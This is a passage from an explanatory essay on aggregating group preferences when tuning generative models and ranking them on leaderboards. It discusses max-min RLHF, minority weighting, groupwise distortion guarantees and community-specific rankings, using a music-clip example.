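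The same paper also measured how well a single pooled score predicts a minority group's choices as the group's share shrinks. With two simulated groups of equal size, the model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group outnumbered the second by 2 to 1, accuracy fell to 49%, and at 10 to 1 it was 42%, worse than guessing. After tuning on the 10-to-1 votes, a language model's answers beat the untuned model's 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With max-min, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so small differences may be due to chance.

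Max-min still needs enough votes from each group to learn that group's score. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that max-min's results for the minority worsened as the minority's share of the data fell. It proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that a small group's score doesn't depend only on its own votes.

Max-min training, which concentrates on the lowest-scoring group, doesn't always raise that group's score the most. In tests on survey questions from several countries, *APPA* (2026) found that max-min often gave groups fairly equal scores, but the worst-off group did better under weights that adapted during training.

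#### How much should a small group count?

The main objection to max-min is that a few people can override many. With equal stakes, a community of 1% gets its clip half the time, just as the 20% minority does, and on average only half of all listeners get what they want. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups, which would give people a reason to split off into new ones. If the insiders split into three gharanas that each want a different alap, each of the four groups gets its clip 25% of the time. The 80% who want fusion then hear it in only a quarter of the output, although no listener has changed their mind.

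Defenders of max-min could reply that a community that never gets anything usable has a stronger complaint than one that gets its choice half the time. This argument is persuasive when the stakes differ greatly, as when one group is mildly disappointed and another can't use the system at all, but less so when two communities care equally about which clip they hear.

Max-min doesn't guarantee that a minority will ever hear its own music, either. Suppose both communities value a compromise clip at 0.6, while switching between their favourites gives each an average of 0.5. Max-min would then always return the compromise, and the insiders would never hear a clip they recognised as an alap.

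Bradley-Terry scores also have no fixed zero. If the developer adds 1 to all the insiders' scores, their average benefit becomes 1 + p, the majority looks worse off at any p above zero, and max-min returns the fusion clip every time. The developer could measure each group's benefit relative to the untuned generator's output. That fixes the zero, but when two groups want opposite things, any change makes one of them worse off, so max-min leaves the generator untuned. The result therefore depends on a comparison between groups that pairwise votes can't provide. The yes-or-no judgements discussed earlier would give each scale a meaningful zero but wouldn't show how one community's loss compares with another's.

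Developers may also want to know how much influence a group has under whichever rule they use. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies how much each participant or group changes the result of tuning. It treats several goals, including maximizing average benefit and limiting harm, as choices among possible ways to distribute influence.

### Giving each community its own clip

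If the system knows who is asking, it can return the idiomatic clip to insiders and the fusion clip to everyone else, so everyone in the 80/20 example gets what they want. This is easy when each listener belongs to one group, but a sitar player may also be a film-music fan. With 20 overlapping communities, there are over a million combinations of memberships, far too many to tune for separately.

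Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) address this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* with a method that keeps a lottery over clips and a weight for each group. When a listener arrives, the method blends the lotteries of all the groups they belong to. After the listener votes, each of those lotteries moves towards the winning clip, and a group gains weight if its lottery would have done better than the blend.

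They prove that with enough votes, the result meets the same distortion bound D for every group at once, measured against the best single lottery for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite, the distortion approaches 1, provided the distance limit allows the generator to return that favourite every time. Adding groups requires few extra votes, but each community needs many votes from its own members. Halving the guaranteed error for a community takes about four times as many of those votes.

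Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they converted into one simulated vote per person. The six overlapping groups included people of similar expertise or age. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.12 when the coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning raised the average benefit across all tasters, but the worst-served group benefited less than it would have from random serving.

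The researchers chose the groups partly because some of them had unusual tastes, so the advantage may be smaller for other groupings. The coffee drinkers also rated every coffee, whereas insiders on a music site may never hear an idiomatic alap there.

#### Confined to a label

Separate outputs can confine listeners to a category. A sitar player who wants something soothing for a waiting room may not want a strict alap. A beginner who has just read about alaps and wants to hear one would get the fusion clip, because the system has grouped them with the majority. Halpern and colleagues mention a similar worry, that personalisation can narrow what people encounter and reinforce their existing views.

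It would help to let the request determine which standard applies. A listener from any community could ask for an alap "as Hindustani musicians would judge it". The developer would still need a score for that community, but would use it to interpret the request, not to classify the listener.

The system could also return several clips. This would be a small change, since MusicLM's public app gave users two for each prompt, but the method of choosing them matters. In the earlier three-clip example, returning the two clips with the highest pooled scores would give listeners the fusion clip and the compromise but leave out the idiomatic clip. Returning each community's favourite would instead give every listener the clip they ranked first, without asking which community they belonged to.

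### Leaderboards

A leaderboard can't randomize its output as a generator can, because readers need one order that stays stable between visits. Gölz and colleagues apply their bounds to Arena, the language-model leaderboard, and show that its top-ranked model could in theory be far less useful on average than one ranked below it. The bounds are worse if the site doesn't pair models independently at random, and Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Music Arena pairs eligible generators at random, so it may be less exposed to this problem.

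A leaderboard could publish a ranking for each community, as Artificial Analysis already does for genres. Arrow's theorem applies within each community too, so these rankings would still have flaws, but a small community's preferences would no longer be outweighed by everyone else's. The obstacle is that too few votes come from people known to belong to each community.

The site would probably still want an overall ranking and would have to decide how much each community counts. Suppose one generator wins 60% of the majority's votes against a rival but only 10% of the insiders' votes. The generator leads as long as insiders cast less than 20% of the votes. If the site gives both communities equal weight, the generator gets 35% and loses.
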